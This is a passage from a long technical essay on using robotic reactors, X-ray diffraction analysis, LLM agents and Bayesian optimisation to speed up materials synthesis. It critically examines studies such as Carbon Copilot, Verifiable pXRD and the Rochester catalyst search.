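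The team later ran a campaign based on the hypothesis that growth depends on how much energy it takes to turn the catalyst's oxide back into metal (Maruyama, Waelder and Rao, 2024). Many combinations of metal, gas and temperature give the same value for this energy, so the team could use it to shrink a huge search space.

Carbon Copilot, the system built around the Peking University reactor, added language models. Li, Wang and colleagues published the full account in *Matter* in January 2025. The system combines two language models with the robotic reactor and several statistical models that predict nanotube density from the growth settings. The goal was to grow a dense array of parallel nanotubes on sapphire, which could serve as the channels of future transistors.

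Carbon_GPT, a customised GPT with a library of papers on carbon, suggested several ways to increase the density, and the researchers decided to look for a better catalyst. They used Carbon_BERT, a smaller model trained further on the carbon literature, which represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar lists to words with related uses. The team used it to rank pairs of metals by how close their numbers were to those for "high-density". They then tested nine pairs, three each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, along with iron, the standard catalyst. Including low-ranked pairs made this a much better test of the ranking than trying only the top pairs. Titanium–platinum, which ranked first, beat iron, and most of the other pairs performed in roughly the predicted order.

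The team tested all ten catalysts under the same ten sets of conditions, which took at least 100 runs. Human scientists had chosen those conditions because they worked well with iron, so this part of the comparison favoured iron, if anything. The team then tuned each catalyst further, by hand or with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next experiment. Unequal tuning could have affected the final ranking.

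Li and colleagues report that they produced a database of more than 500 results in 43 days, or about 12 a day. This is plausible because the reactor can make more than 30 runs a day, so it worked at only about 40% of its capacity. They say that measuring the nanotubes limited their speed. Researchers had to image the samples with an electron microscope, and they judged the alignment by eye. They also say the traditional process could take more than a year, but they did not run a conventional project for comparison.

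The team also used the database to grow arrays with a density chosen in advance. Its statistical models can simulate a million runs in 20 minutes, and the researchers picked the settings whose predicted density was closest to the target. Of the 79 settings the models suggested, 31 hit the target. Another model, which predicts whether any nanotubes will grow at all, cut the list to 49 suggestions with 27 hits. It therefore removed 30 runs and lost four hits, so the average number of runs per hit fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Human scientists kept 60 of the same 79 suggestions, including 29 hits.

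The paper gives the success rate as 56.25%, although 27 of 49 is 55.1%. All four of its success rates match the printed counts if each total is reduced by one, so the error is minor. The definition of a hit matters more. Li and colleagues allowed a margin of 10% in the logarithm of the score, and the score is proportional to density. If this means 10% of the logarithm's value, an array meant to have 25 nanotubes per micrometre would count as a hit at any density from about 11 to 59. This control is useful for such a difficult process, but far from precise.

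Qian, Li and colleagues (2025) reused the data in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Holistic Design of Catalysts Tailored for Semiconducting Carbon Nanotube Growth*, which looked for catalysts that favour semiconducting nanotubes over metallic ones, which ruin transistors. DFT supported their idea of shining light on the catalyst during growth so that it passes electrons to the nanotubes. They ranked 54 candidates using models trained on more than 700 earlier runs, along with published electronic data and a language model that related each compound to photocatalysis. They tested three of the top six, and all three gave more than 91% semiconducting nanotubes. The best, FeTiO₃, gave 97% in the comparison with iron and 98.6% at its peak.

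Iron gave 67% semiconducting nanotubes, about what chance would produce, since two in three of the possible structures are semiconducting. Qian and colleagues used iron as the control and tested no low-ranked candidates, so the experiment supports the idea about light better than it supports the ranking. The selectivity appeared with methane, but illumination made no obvious difference when ethanol supplied the carbon, a dependence that a model ranking only catalysts would not capture.

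### Language models and scarce data

Few laboratories have 500 comparable runs, and the literature is a poor substitute. *Material Synthesis 2025 (MatSyn25) Dataset for 2D Materials* (2025) notes that materials one or a few atoms thick still lacked a large, systematic collection of synthesis data, and introduces one extracted from papers. Biswajeet and Kadkhodaei had just 164 entries for predicting how many layers of graphene would grow. Each entry had up to ten attributes, such as temperature, pressure, growth time and five gas flows, but many values were missing.

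The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to fill in missing values in the table, and tested the method by hiding known values and comparing the model's guesses with them. They also used an LLM to convert inconsistent substrate names into comparable lists of numbers, and grouped continuous settings into bands. An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the improved table reached 65% accuracy with two categories, up from 39%, and 72% with three, up from 52%.

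The starting accuracy of 39% is worse than chance for two equally common categories, so the gain partly reflects how bad the original table was. Some of the gain also came from the banding, which needs no LLM. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the classifier when the team trained it to make the prediction from the same data, so the LLM was more useful for preparing the data than for predicting the outcome. A guessed gas flow cannot replace a recorded one, and Biswajeet and Kadkhodaei did not grow any graphene to test the predictions.

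Kadkhodaei has since turned to materials that are not the most stable form of their elements. *Improving Scarce Data Workflows and Generating Hypotheses for Metastable Chemical Vapor Deposition*, a 2026 conference talk, describes an LLM that searches selected papers on CVD diamond and proposes growth mechanisms and conditions. Diamond can grow from a gas even though graphite is more stable, because atomic hydrogen removes graphite from the surface faster than it removes diamond. The aim is to find out whether similar routes exist for boron-rich materials that otherwise form only at high pressure. So far the project has produced hypotheses but no new material. If one of the proposed routes worked, CVD could make some candidates that energy-above-hull filters reject.

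*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes how an LLM agent can run an atomic layer deposition machine through a small set of permitted commands, which other software translates into hardware instructions. The restriction matters because an LLM can respond differently to the same prompt, and a bad instruction could damage the machine. In a chip factory, contamination from one step can spread through several others before anyone notices.

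*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (September 2026) described an LLM that wrote recipes for a sputtering machine. The LLM had to write in a fixed format and could draw on the laboratory's earlier records. X-ray mirrors consist of very thin alternating layers, and the researchers checked the results by measuring how the films reflected X-rays. Sputtering suits such an agent better than CVD because a layer's thickness is roughly its growth rate multiplied by time, and there is less chemistry to predict.

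### Getting more from one reactor

In a graded sample, the composition changes gradually from one side to the other, so one run tests many mixtures. In the illustrative search above, putting one of the five settings on a gradient would reduce 3,125 runs to 625, which would take 15 months. *Widely Tuneable Composition and Crystallinity of Graded Na1+xTaO3±δ Thin Films* applied the idea to sodium tantalate with a form of CVD that uses beams of precursor. It compared growth rates at different positions with the calculated flow of tantalum at each, which also helped show which of the two growth regimes applied. Temperature and pressure are harder to vary across a sample. A graded film also doesn't reduce the number of points to measure, and measurement was already the slow step for Carbon Copilot.

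At Uppsala University, a system nicknamed BERTHA will combine graded films with fast deposition. According to *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026), it sputters up to six metals in a few minutes and then heats the film in hydrogen sulphide to form the final compound. The second stage resembles CVD because a gas reacts with a hot surface, but the metals do not need volatile precursors.

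Measuring a film as it grows saves time and reduces failed runs, since an operator or a program can correct the growth or stop it early. Molecular beam epitaxy has long used electron diffraction, in which electrons glance off the growing surface and form a pattern that reveals its structure. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) uses software to interpret these patterns and steer the growth of single atomic layers. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have released *An Open-Source Hardware and Software Toolkit to Enable Agentic RHEED-Guided Thin-Film Synthesis* (2026), which lets other laboratories connect AI agents to the same technique.

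Electrons scatter in dense gas, so electron diffraction is difficult at the pressures of most CVD, and light works better. ARES used scattered laser light, and the atomic layer deposition machine that Yanguas-Gil describes measures film thickness from reflected light. Data recorded during growth can also help predict the finished product, which is the subject of *Beyond Synthesis Conditions* (2026), a Japanese project on dense "forests" of carbon nanotubes.

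Automating an existing machine may be cheaper than buying another. *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026) reports that a team fitted automatic controls to an existing university chamber with a modest investment, then used Bayesian optimisation to reduce the electric field needed to switch the film's polarisation. The researchers stress that software must also collect the readings from every sensor in one place for anyone to learn from the runs later.

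Automation often does not extend to moving samples from growth to measurement. In *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026), a robotic arm moves gallium oxide films in and out of the growth chamber, and software analyses the measurements and starts the next run. A person must still carry each sample to the optical instrument, so the system cannot work unattended overnight.

### Reactor hours or process knowledge

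For a new material, knowledge of the process is usually scarcer than reactor hours. Carbon Copilot's reactor could make nearly 11,000 runs a year, 22 times as many as the illustrative laboratory. But adding two more settings at five levels each would multiply the combinations by 25, more than cancelling that gain. Extra reactors add runs in proportion to their number, while each extra setting multiplies the number of combinations to search. A good hypothesis, such as the Air Force laboratory's about catalyst oxides, can remove several settings from the search at once.

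Much of this knowledge comes only from reactor runs. Geoffrey Pourtois of the Belgian research centre imec told Semiconductor Engineering's *Machine Learning Tools Accelerate Materials Discovery* that new materials do not have enough data for a process model. Because a recipe depends on the reactor, the most useful runs are on the machine that will make the film. Laboratories without access to a suitable reactor are therefore limited by capacity, however much their chemists or LLMs know. Factories that already have a working recipe and need more output are also limited by capacity.

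The thin-film insulators from the previous section show how the two limits combine. At 30 runs each, 500 candidates would need 15,000 runs, which would take 30 years on the illustrative reactor or about 500 days at Carbon Copilot's top speed. But since specialists found only one of the LLMs' recipes plausible, faster reactors would be of little use until someone found suitable precursors and reactions.

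CVD is a bottleneck only for some materials. Chips, LEDs and many sensors need films, and *Characterization and Evaluation of Engineered Coating Techniques for Different Cutting Tools* describes hard coatings that grow at 800–1,150 °C. Graphene, aligned nanotubes and large diamond films also depend on growth from gas. Most solid electrolytes, zeolites and oxide ceramics do not, and chemists can test them first as powders. For those materials, a shortage of CVD reactors would matter only if a later device needed them as films.

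## Measuring what was made

Measurement limited Carbon Copilot's pace more than growing the material did. Measuring a new material means finding out what the sample is, usually with X-ray diffraction (XRD), and whether it is useful, which can take months. A shortage of machine time or of people who can interpret the results can delay either job.

### How XRD identifies a sample

A crystal contains many sets of parallel planes of atoms. X-rays that reflect from neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

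**nλ = 2d sin θ**

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between planes, θ the angle between the beam and the planes, and n a whole number. The usual copper source gives a wavelength of 1.5406 ångströms, so planes 3.00 ångströms apart produce a peak at θ = 14.88°. Instruments plot twice this angle, 29.76°. If the planes were 1% farther apart, the peak would move to 29.46°, a shift a laboratory instrument can easily detect. The positions of the peaks therefore give the size and shape of the repeating cell, and their heights depend on which atoms the cell contains and how those atoms are arranged.

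A powder has grains facing in every direction, so one scan records all the peaks as a single curve. The chemist compares this curve with those of known compounds. The International Centre for Diffraction Data (ICDD) sells a widely used reference database, whose 2026 release has 1,126,213 entries, more than 472,300 of them inorganic. A compound that nobody has made has no measured entry, so the chemist calculates a pattern from its predicted structure and compares the curve with that.

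A match of peak positions is only a first identification. The next step is Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the whole curve from a model of the crystals in the sample and adjusts the model until the curve fits. The adjustable quantities include the cell dimensions, the atomic positions, the share of each position that an element occupies, and the background. The usual measure of the remaining error is

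**R_wp = 100 × √[ Σ w(y − c)² / Σ wy² ]**

where y is the measured intensity at each angle, c the calculated intensity, and w a weight that is larger for more precise points. Refinement also estimates how much of each crystal the sample contains, from the size of its contribution to the curve and the mass and volume of its cell.

Software cannot safely adjust every quantity at once, because some of them have similar effects. A small misalignment of the instrument, for example, moves the peaks in much the same way as a change in cell size. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) describes an LLM agent for refinement whose rules forbid adjusting those two together. Refinement takes skill as well as computing, because chemists must learn to start adjusting the quantities in a sensible order and to inspect the fit after each change.

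### Why a pattern can mislead

Most first attempts produce mixtures. Each crystalline compound adds its own peaks, and a strong peak from a by-product can hide the one peak that distinguishes the target. Matching software usually starts by finding separate peaks, and the instrument maker Rigaku notes that it can miss the right compounds when peaks overlap or broaden. Very small crystals produce broad peaks. Rigaku describes a neural network that analyzes the whole curve instead and helped most with poorly crystalline ingredients.

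The network still had trouble with amorphous material, in which the atoms have no regular pattern. Such material produces a broad hump in the diffraction pattern that is easy to mistake for background. An ordinary refinement calculates proportions from the crystalline part alone, so a sample that is 30% glass, 35% target and 35% by-product would come out as 50% target.

Disorder is harder to detect, and it matters most for the lists of predicted compounds. X-rays scatter from electrons, so an atom's contribution is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. Suppose two metals whose atoms have A and B electrons alternate regularly through a crystal. If we ignore the other atoms, the strength of the main peaks is proportional to (A + B)². The alternation adds extra peaks with strength proportional to (A − B)², and these vanish if the metals mix at random.

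For tantalum and chromium, with 73 and 24 electrons, the extra peaks are about a quarter as strong as the main ones, so their absence is good evidence of disorder. For terbium and samarium, with 65 and 62, they are about 1,800 times weaker than the main peaks and would usually disappear in the noise. An ordinary XRD scan could therefore neither confirm nor rule out the ordered TbSmSeO₂ on GNoME's list. Lithium, with three electrons, is also hard to locate beside heavy atoms, which complicates battery research.

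A low error does not prove that a model is right. Wu and Sun point out that a wrong model fitted to poor data can have a lower error than an excellent model fitted to precise data. For example, if a smooth background doubles the measured intensity at every angle and the misfit stays the same size, R_wp falls by half, with the usual weights, although the model is no better. According to Helix, a Northwestern University magazine, the dispute over the A-Lab's 2023 results was partly about the accuracy of its XRD identifications.

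Other instruments can resolve some of these ambiguities. Neutrons scatter from nuclei, so neutron diffraction can distinguish some elements that look alike in X-ray diffraction and can locate light atoms better. The beam of an electron microscope makes each element give off X-rays of characteristic energies, which show the composition of individual grains. A grain with far more chromium than tantalum, for instance, could not be a compound with equal amounts of the two.

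### Whether the sample is useful

Property tests vary much more in length than XRD scans. An optical test of a film can be very quick. The PNNL chemists let their electrolyte rest for two hours at each temperature before measuring its conductivity, so five temperatures would take at least ten hours. Finding a superconductor's critical temperature, below which it loses all electrical resistance, requires cooling it. Cooling from 300 to 2 kelvin at an assumed two degrees a minute takes about two and a half hours.

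These tests also need interpretation. A thin thread of a superconducting impurity can carry current through a sample that is otherwise not superconducting, so physicists check how much of the sample expels a magnetic field. A pressed powder may conduct ions poorly because its grains are in poor contact, which may explain part of the gap between the electrolyte's measured and simulated conductivity.

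Battery lifetime is slow to measure for a different reason. A cell that takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge needs 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to complete 1,000 cycles. At five hours each way, the same test takes nearly 14 months. Testing equipment can run many cells side by side, so a laboratory could solve a shortage of capacity by buying more channels. Cycling one cell for each of the A-Lab's 1,245 targets a year would require about 284 channels at the faster rate.

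More test channels would not shorten the wait for each result. If every round of experiments depends on the lifetimes measured in the last one, ten rounds would still take 833 days (2.3 years). Better predictions could help by replacing part of the test. A model that predicted a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles would cut the ten rounds to 83 days, if its predictions held up for new materials, for which it would have the least training data.

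Machine time rarely limits XRD in the same way. At an assumed half hour per scan, one diffractometer could scan 48 samples a day, six times as many as Prein and colleagues made and analysed in a day. If the instrument costs $300,000, lasts ten years and scans 5,000 samples a year, each scan costs about $6 before repairs. If a specialist costs $100,000 a year, two hours on a difficult refinement cost about $110. With these invented figures, the specialist's time costs more than the scan unless the instrument scans fewer than about 270 samples a year.

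### Shared instruments and the agents that run them

Some measurements require a synchrotron, a large ring of fast electrons that gives off extremely bright X-rays. The beam can separate peaks that overlap in a laboratory scan and can be focused on spots a thousandth of a millimetre across. Synchrotrons are too expensive for every university to have one, so researchers apply for beam time, usually months ahead, and get a few days. This limits how much they can measure, so even a few wasted minutes matter.

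In one task, *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) asked its LLM agents to scan an area 100 micrometres square, in steps of one micrometre with 0.01 seconds at each point. The exposures add up to 100 seconds. A beamline doing nothing else could make 864 such scans a day, but only 123 if someone needed ten minutes after each scan to decide where to look next. Removing that delay would increase output sevenfold without new equipment.

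The agents were better at following instructions than at interpreting images. Harder tasks required them to find a particle in an image and move the beam there, or to compare two images and choose a bright, isolated spot. Correcting the agents and storing the corrections helped with text-based tasks but had little effect on visual reasoning. This is a serious weakness because many beamline decisions depend on what an image shows, according to *EAA* (2026), which describes agents built on models that process images.

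The AI X-ray scientist is a recent example of a system that handles an experiment from start to finish. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that Arun Bansil of Northeastern University and colleagues built it with SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, to set up and run experiments and to change its approach when necessary. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in July 2026.

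The task was to align a single crystal. Unlike a powder, a single crystal reflects X-rays only when it faces the right way, so someone has to work out its orientation before collecting data. According to Wu and Sun's comparison of such systems, the test covered two real materials and 22 runs with three LLMs. The test shows that an LLM can align a crystal, but it is too small to show how often one would succeed on the variety of crystals that visitors bring to a synchrotron. After alignment, the crystal still has to be identified.

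Software can choose what to measure next without an LLM. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) linked two beamlines through software that grouped similar measurements and used a statistical model to pick the next position. Suggestions based on diffraction went into the queues of both beamlines, and another program removed duplicates. The software for X-ray absorption, the second technique, produced reports but could not add to the queue.

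In October 2026 SLAC announced a larger project called SPIRE. According to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026), an AI agent will interpret data as they arrive, direct robotic arms, adjust the samples and the beam, and pass the most valuable results to the researchers. Partners include Argonne, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. The stated aim is to cut the time between collecting data and understanding them, so SLAC evidently considers analysis a large part of the delay.

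### Language models that interpret patterns

Fitting a diffraction pattern suits an LLM agent because the agent can test its own answers. Software can calculate the pattern of any proposed structure in moments and compare it with the measured one, and the agent can then revise the structure and try again. *Verifiable pXRD* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark of 200 simulated patterns. The solver receives the wavelength, the pattern and the compound's formula, and must return the full crystal structure.

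Half of the crystals come from the Materials Project. The others are new and appear in none of the databases or training sets the researchers checked. The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol first on its own and then with more and more help.

| What the LLM had | Database crystals solved (of 100) | New crystals solved (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning only | 30 | 24 | 27% |
| Programming tools and crystal databases | 60 | 44 | 52% |
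| Diffraction software as well | 58 | 56 | 57% |
| Lessons from 50 practice problems as well | 77 | 61 | 69% |

Even without tools, the LLM came close to the best specialised programs, which solved 30.5–32% with one answer per problem. On the new crystals it did slightly better than any of them, with 24 against at most 20. The diffraction software helped only on the new crystals, because looking up a crystal that is already in a database works about as well.

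The new crystals were of two kinds, a distinction that matters for materials discovery. Half were known structure types with different elements, and the best agent solved 40 of those 50. The other half had unfamiliar arrangements of atoms, and it solved 21. Counting a problem as solved if any of the agent's suggested structures was right raised its total only from 138 to 141.

The simulated patterns were cleaner than those from real samples. They had no background, impurities or preferred orientation, which is the tendency of flat grains to lie the same way and distort the peak heights. The solver was also given the formula, which a chemist with an unexpected product does not know. Chen, Bai and colleagues therefore then worked on 15 measured patterns of mixtures from solid-state synthesis. They had one agent create practice mixtures with known answers, study another agent's mistakes, and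 write instructions and tools for that second agent.

This practice improved the average fit on the real patterns. In one case the agent identified a crystal missing from its reference library by taking a related structure and replacing some of the elements. Chemists use the same method, which is valuable in searching for new compounds. The better average fit is weaker evidence, because nobody supplied the true answers for the measured samples and a wrong structure can also improve the fit.

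Wu and Sun tested more of the work around a fit. Their benchmark has 100 questions about analysis and 34 complete tasks on measured X-ray and neutron data. Ten LLMs averaged 61.9 out of 100 on the questions and 53.7 on the complete tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest overall, at 81.1. The LLMs were best at reviewing the history of a refinement and deciding whether to accept its result. They were much weaker at choosing the next adjustment, estimating the proportions of a mixture and carrying out the refinement itself.

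That pattern suggests dividing the work so that conventional software does the fitting and an LLM checks the results and flags the doubtful ones. The agent in *AutoXRD* works partly in this way. For structured steps, the agent has to predict how a change will affect the fit, and fixed rules reject the change if the prediction fails or the result is physically impossible. Removing any of the agent's six components lowered its performance.

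LLMs have made similar progress with neutron data. *Rongzai agent* (2026) describes a system that plans a refinement, runs it and revises its plan until the fit converges. Wu and Sun report that its test covered five materials and 20 runs. Its developers built it because projects that produce many datasets depend on expert judgement, which they call a critical bottleneck.

### More data than the scientists could interpret

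Periodic Labs, a company in Menlo Park, California, has trained a model on its own measurements. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, founded the company with Ekin Dogus Cubuk of the GNoME project. In September 2026 it released Periodic Neon, a model of about a trillion parameters that interprets XRD patterns. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports Periodic's claim that Neon outscored GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark (*ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026). Chen, Bai and colleagues attribute Periodic's progress on mixtures to the extra training and to letting the model compute for longer on each pattern.

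The comparison supports the idea that models learn something from laboratory data that they do not learn from general training, but it is less clear how much of the advantage would carry over to another laboratory. A benchmark and a training set from the same company probably share instruments, kinds of chemistry and preparation habits, all of which affect a pattern.

Fedus also explained in an October 2026 podcast why the company needed such a model. It had built the laboratory because published data were too scarce and unreliable. But soon after a small version of the laboratory started work, he said, its scientists and engineers told him they could not understand all the data and needed help, which he had not expected.

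This is one founder's account, and his company develops models for this job. But *Verifiable pXRD* and *Rongzai agent* also describe interpretation as a bottleneck, and the invented costs above support the same conclusion. It also fits the definition of a knowledge limit, since more diffractometers would only have added to the backlog of uninterpreted data. For a university group that waits months for beam time, however, better interpretation helps mainly by getting more information from each hour on the instrument.

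How much an LLM would help depends on how easily people can catch its mistakes. A specialist who needs two hours to interpret a difficult pattern would finish four in an eight-hour day. If an agent proposed an answer for each pattern, the specialist might need only 20 minutes to check it. If the agent is right 69% of the time, as on the simulated benchmark, and the specialist redoes the rest, the average time per pattern falls to 57 minutes and the day's output rises to about eight. If the agent were always right but the specialist still checked every answer, output would rise to 24. The gain shrinks if checking takes longer, and an undetected error could lead the laboratory to pursue a material it never made.

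Some of Periodic's work with customers also involves interpreting data. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that Periodic's agents help engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer understand experimental data on heat in chips and test fixes faster. The measurements already exist, so the LLM's value here comes from choosing the next experiment sooner.

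Interpreting a result also requires knowing what the experimenter did and why. Fedus said that old data are almost useless without the hypothesis behind them and some indication of whether the result was a success. Periodic first tried to record this context by having its scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but they disliked it. They now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

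## Using language models to need fewer experiments

After measuring a sample, chemists have to decide which recipe to try next. Bayesian optimisation is the standard statistical method for this, and LLMs may be able to supply the chemical knowledge it lacks.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

The chemist first decides which settings to vary, the range for each, and what score to maximise, such as the percentage of the target in the powder. The chemist then runs a few experiments spread across those ranges, and software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for any untried recipe. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so the uncertainty grows with distance from the recipes already tried.

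A rule called an acquisition function then combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number for each recipe. A common choice is the expected improvement:

**EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ**

Here μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and b the best score so far. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve at z. Suppose the best powder so far is 60% pure. The model predicts 62% for recipe A, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 55% for recipe B, with an uncertainty of 15. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for A and 3.8 for B. The software therefore picks B, which will probably be less pure than A but could be much purer. The chemist runs B, the software refits the model with the new result, and the cycle repeats until the score is good enough or the money runs out.

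*Data-knowledge dual-driven intelligent framework for full-chain, experiment-efficient synthesis of 2D dendrites* (2026) applied the method to CVD of rhenium diselenide, a material that grows in very thin layers. Trying every combination of five settings would have taken 4,752 runs, or about a year and a half at eight to ten a day. Bayesian optimisation took 60 runs, or about a week. The reported reduction of about 98% is relative to the full grid, which no chemist would run. Sixty recipes picked at random from the grid would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of recipes.

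### Where a language model can help

A Gaussian process normally starts with no chemical knowledge, so its first experiments are little better than guesses. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of the same organic reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The optimiser overtook them by the fifteenth experiment and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists did.

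An LLM that has read the literature might provide the chemists' early advantage by suggesting a range for each setting and a set of starting recipes. Halving the ranges of five settings leaves 1/32 of the original search space. But if the best recipe lies outside the new ranges, the optimiser will never find it. An LLM can also choose every trial, or predict results in place of the Gaussian process. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes LLM agents that set up and manage whole campaigns of Bayesian optimisation.

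LLMs might also help to explain failures, but the evidence is thin. In *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025), researchers growing barium titanate over graphene stopped between phases to review the data and found that an early outlier had badly skewed the statistical model. An LLM could help with such reviews. In the Johns Hopkins trial, however, almost all of the LLM's revised recipes for unreported oxides failed.

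### Acceleration factors

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments that a baseline method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number that the new method needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach 90% purity and Bayesian optimisation takes 20, the factor is 3. The enhancement factor is the new method's best result divided by the baseline's best result after the same number of experiments. If random choice has reached 75% purity after 20 experiments and Bayesian optimisation has reached 90%, the factor is 1.2.

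Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 acceleration factors from the literature, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. They report that enhancement factors vary by more than two orders of magnitude, although the peak values they quote range from 1.1 to 23.

Much of the variation comes from the choice of baseline. Most studies compared their method with random choice or an evenly spaced grid, which few chemists would use. The collection has only one factor comparing Bayesian optimisation with human researchers, and it is 1.3, for a search over a single temperature.

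The acceleration factor also depends on the target. For one search for tough mechanical structures, it is 18 if the target is the best result from the grid and 56 if the target is the best result from the optimiser. Random choice needs about 69 experiments for a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, but only seven for one in the top 10%, so a demanding target leaves far more room for acceleration.

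The speedup also depends on which property is being optimised. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) simulated searches through 921 films of iron, cobalt and nickel whose properties other researchers had already measured. Bayesian optimisation was 55 times as fast as random choice at finding the film that most strongly rotates polarised light, but only five times as fast at finding the film that is hardest to demagnetise.

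The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible score divided by the median score. If a typical recipe gives 80% purity, no method can have an enhancement factor above 1.25. Adesiji and colleagues found that the factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 50 to 100 experiments for five settings, and then declines as random search catches up. Only seven of their 33 acceleration factors came from new laboratory work with both methods. The rest came from replays of old data or calculations.

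### The MIT–Toyota study

Sheng and colleagues, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, used Qwen2.5-14B, a small LLM that runs on a laptop, to choose the ranges and starting recipes for their Rb₃BiI₆ films. Using papers from four literature searches, the model set a range for each of five settings (spin speed, concentration, heating temperature, the ratio of the two solvents and the ratio of the two iodides) and proposed 12 recipes.

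The baseline also had 12 starting recipes, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into 12 bands and uses each band once so that the recipes cover the ranges evenly. The ranges were the usual ones for spin coating, such as heating at 100–300 °C. The team coated three films with each recipe and photographed them with a camera that records a spectrum at every pixel. Software then used the images to score each film's coverage, uniformity and probable purity within ten minutes.

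In this first batch, nine of the LLM's 36 films were Pareto-optimal (the best trade-offs between the three scores), against three of the baseline's 36. Both campaigns then used the same Bayesian optimisation program for three rounds of six recipes. The LLM-started campaign kept its lead, and in the last round the baseline produced no more films that met the team's standard.

The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. Sheng and colleagues say that testing a Latin hypercube within the LLM's narrower ranges would show whether it chose good recipes or only good ranges. If all 72 films were independent, a gap of nine to three or wider would occur by chance about 11% of the time, but the three films from each recipe are not independent. The differences in uniformity and estimated purity were clearer, but those tests also treated every film as independent. Each campaign was run only once, so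 luck may also explain part of the LLM's lead.

The films are probably the unreported compound the team wanted. The XRD pattern fits a cubic cell 12.64 ångströms wide, with small peaks from the known compound Rb₃Bi₂I₉. The fitting method tests the size of the cell but not the positions of the atoms. The team also did not measure the proportions of the elements or rule out another known compound, Rb₇Bi₃I₁₆. Sheng and colleagues call the identification provisional.

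### The Rochester catalyst study

*Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the LLM. Each candidate is a written procedure for making and testing a catalyst. Software adds the five most similar past experiments to the prompt, and the LLM predicts the candidate's result. The team estimated uncertainty from the probabilities the LLM assigns to different answers, then multiplied it by five because the raw values were too small. An ordinary acquisition function then picks the next experiment.

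Scoring hundreds of thousands of candidates this way would be expensive, so the LLM first writes an imaginary procedure that should beat the best result so far by about 20%. Software then retrieves real candidates that resemble it, and the LLM scores only those.

The University of Rochester team looked for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide and water. Thermodynamics limits the yield of this reaction, so the researchers could tell how close they were to the best possible result. Their first pool had 3,720 candidates, all containing platinum. Two LLM-guided campaigns reached yields above 20%, which is about the limit, within six experiments. The researchers compared them with a single series of six random experiments.

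The second pool had about 360,000 candidates made from cheap, safe metals. The team left out iron, copper, nickel and cobalt, which are already known for this kind of chemistry, so that an expert could not easily guess a winner. The campaign began with two experiments chosen to be very different, and the LLM guided the next eight. The best catalyst contained potassium, zinc, zirconium and molybdenum on cerium oxide and gave a yield of 18.0% at 300 °C, where the limit is about 23%. Its yield moved closer to the limit in a longer test. Campaigns with two OpenAI models converged on the same metals in the same ratios.

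In the University of Rochester's *Researchers use large language models to discover recipes for novel materials*, Marc Porosoff said his team found an ideal candidate in just ten experiments out of about 360,000. Those two numbers don't show how much the method sped up the search, because the paper reports no baseline for the larger pool. If 7% of the candidates were equally good, ten random experiments would have about an even chance of finding one. The true share is unknown, although a catalyst with the same metals in other proportions performed much worse, so not every candidate was equally good.

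The team did compare methods on past data from about 12,800 experiments on converting methane. GPT-4o and a Gaussian process each took about ten new experiments to reach the top 1%, but the LLM needed less setting up because the Gaussian process required several modelling choices. When the team replaced the real results with random ones, the LLM's performance fell to that of random search, so it had been using the results and not only remembering good catalysts.

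### Studies that found little or no benefit

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the same kind of check in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* and got the opposite result. Their LLM agents searched more than 18,000 genes for those with a particular effect on cells, choosing 128 in each of five rounds. Giving the agents shuffled results made no real difference. On one dataset, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 hits with true results and 58 with shuffled ones, so its choices came from what the model had learned in training.

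That knowledge still had some value. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Claude found more hits than the classical methods on three of the five gene datasets, although those methods worked from numerical descriptions of the genes supplied by small open models. The paper concludes that classical methods consistently beat the agents, but its tables show this mainly for the small open models.

The two checks differ in how much data the LLM received and what it had to do. At Rochester, it received the five most relevant results and predicted one number, and a fixed rule made the choice. Gupta and colleagues' agents received the whole history and had to choose 128 genes at once.

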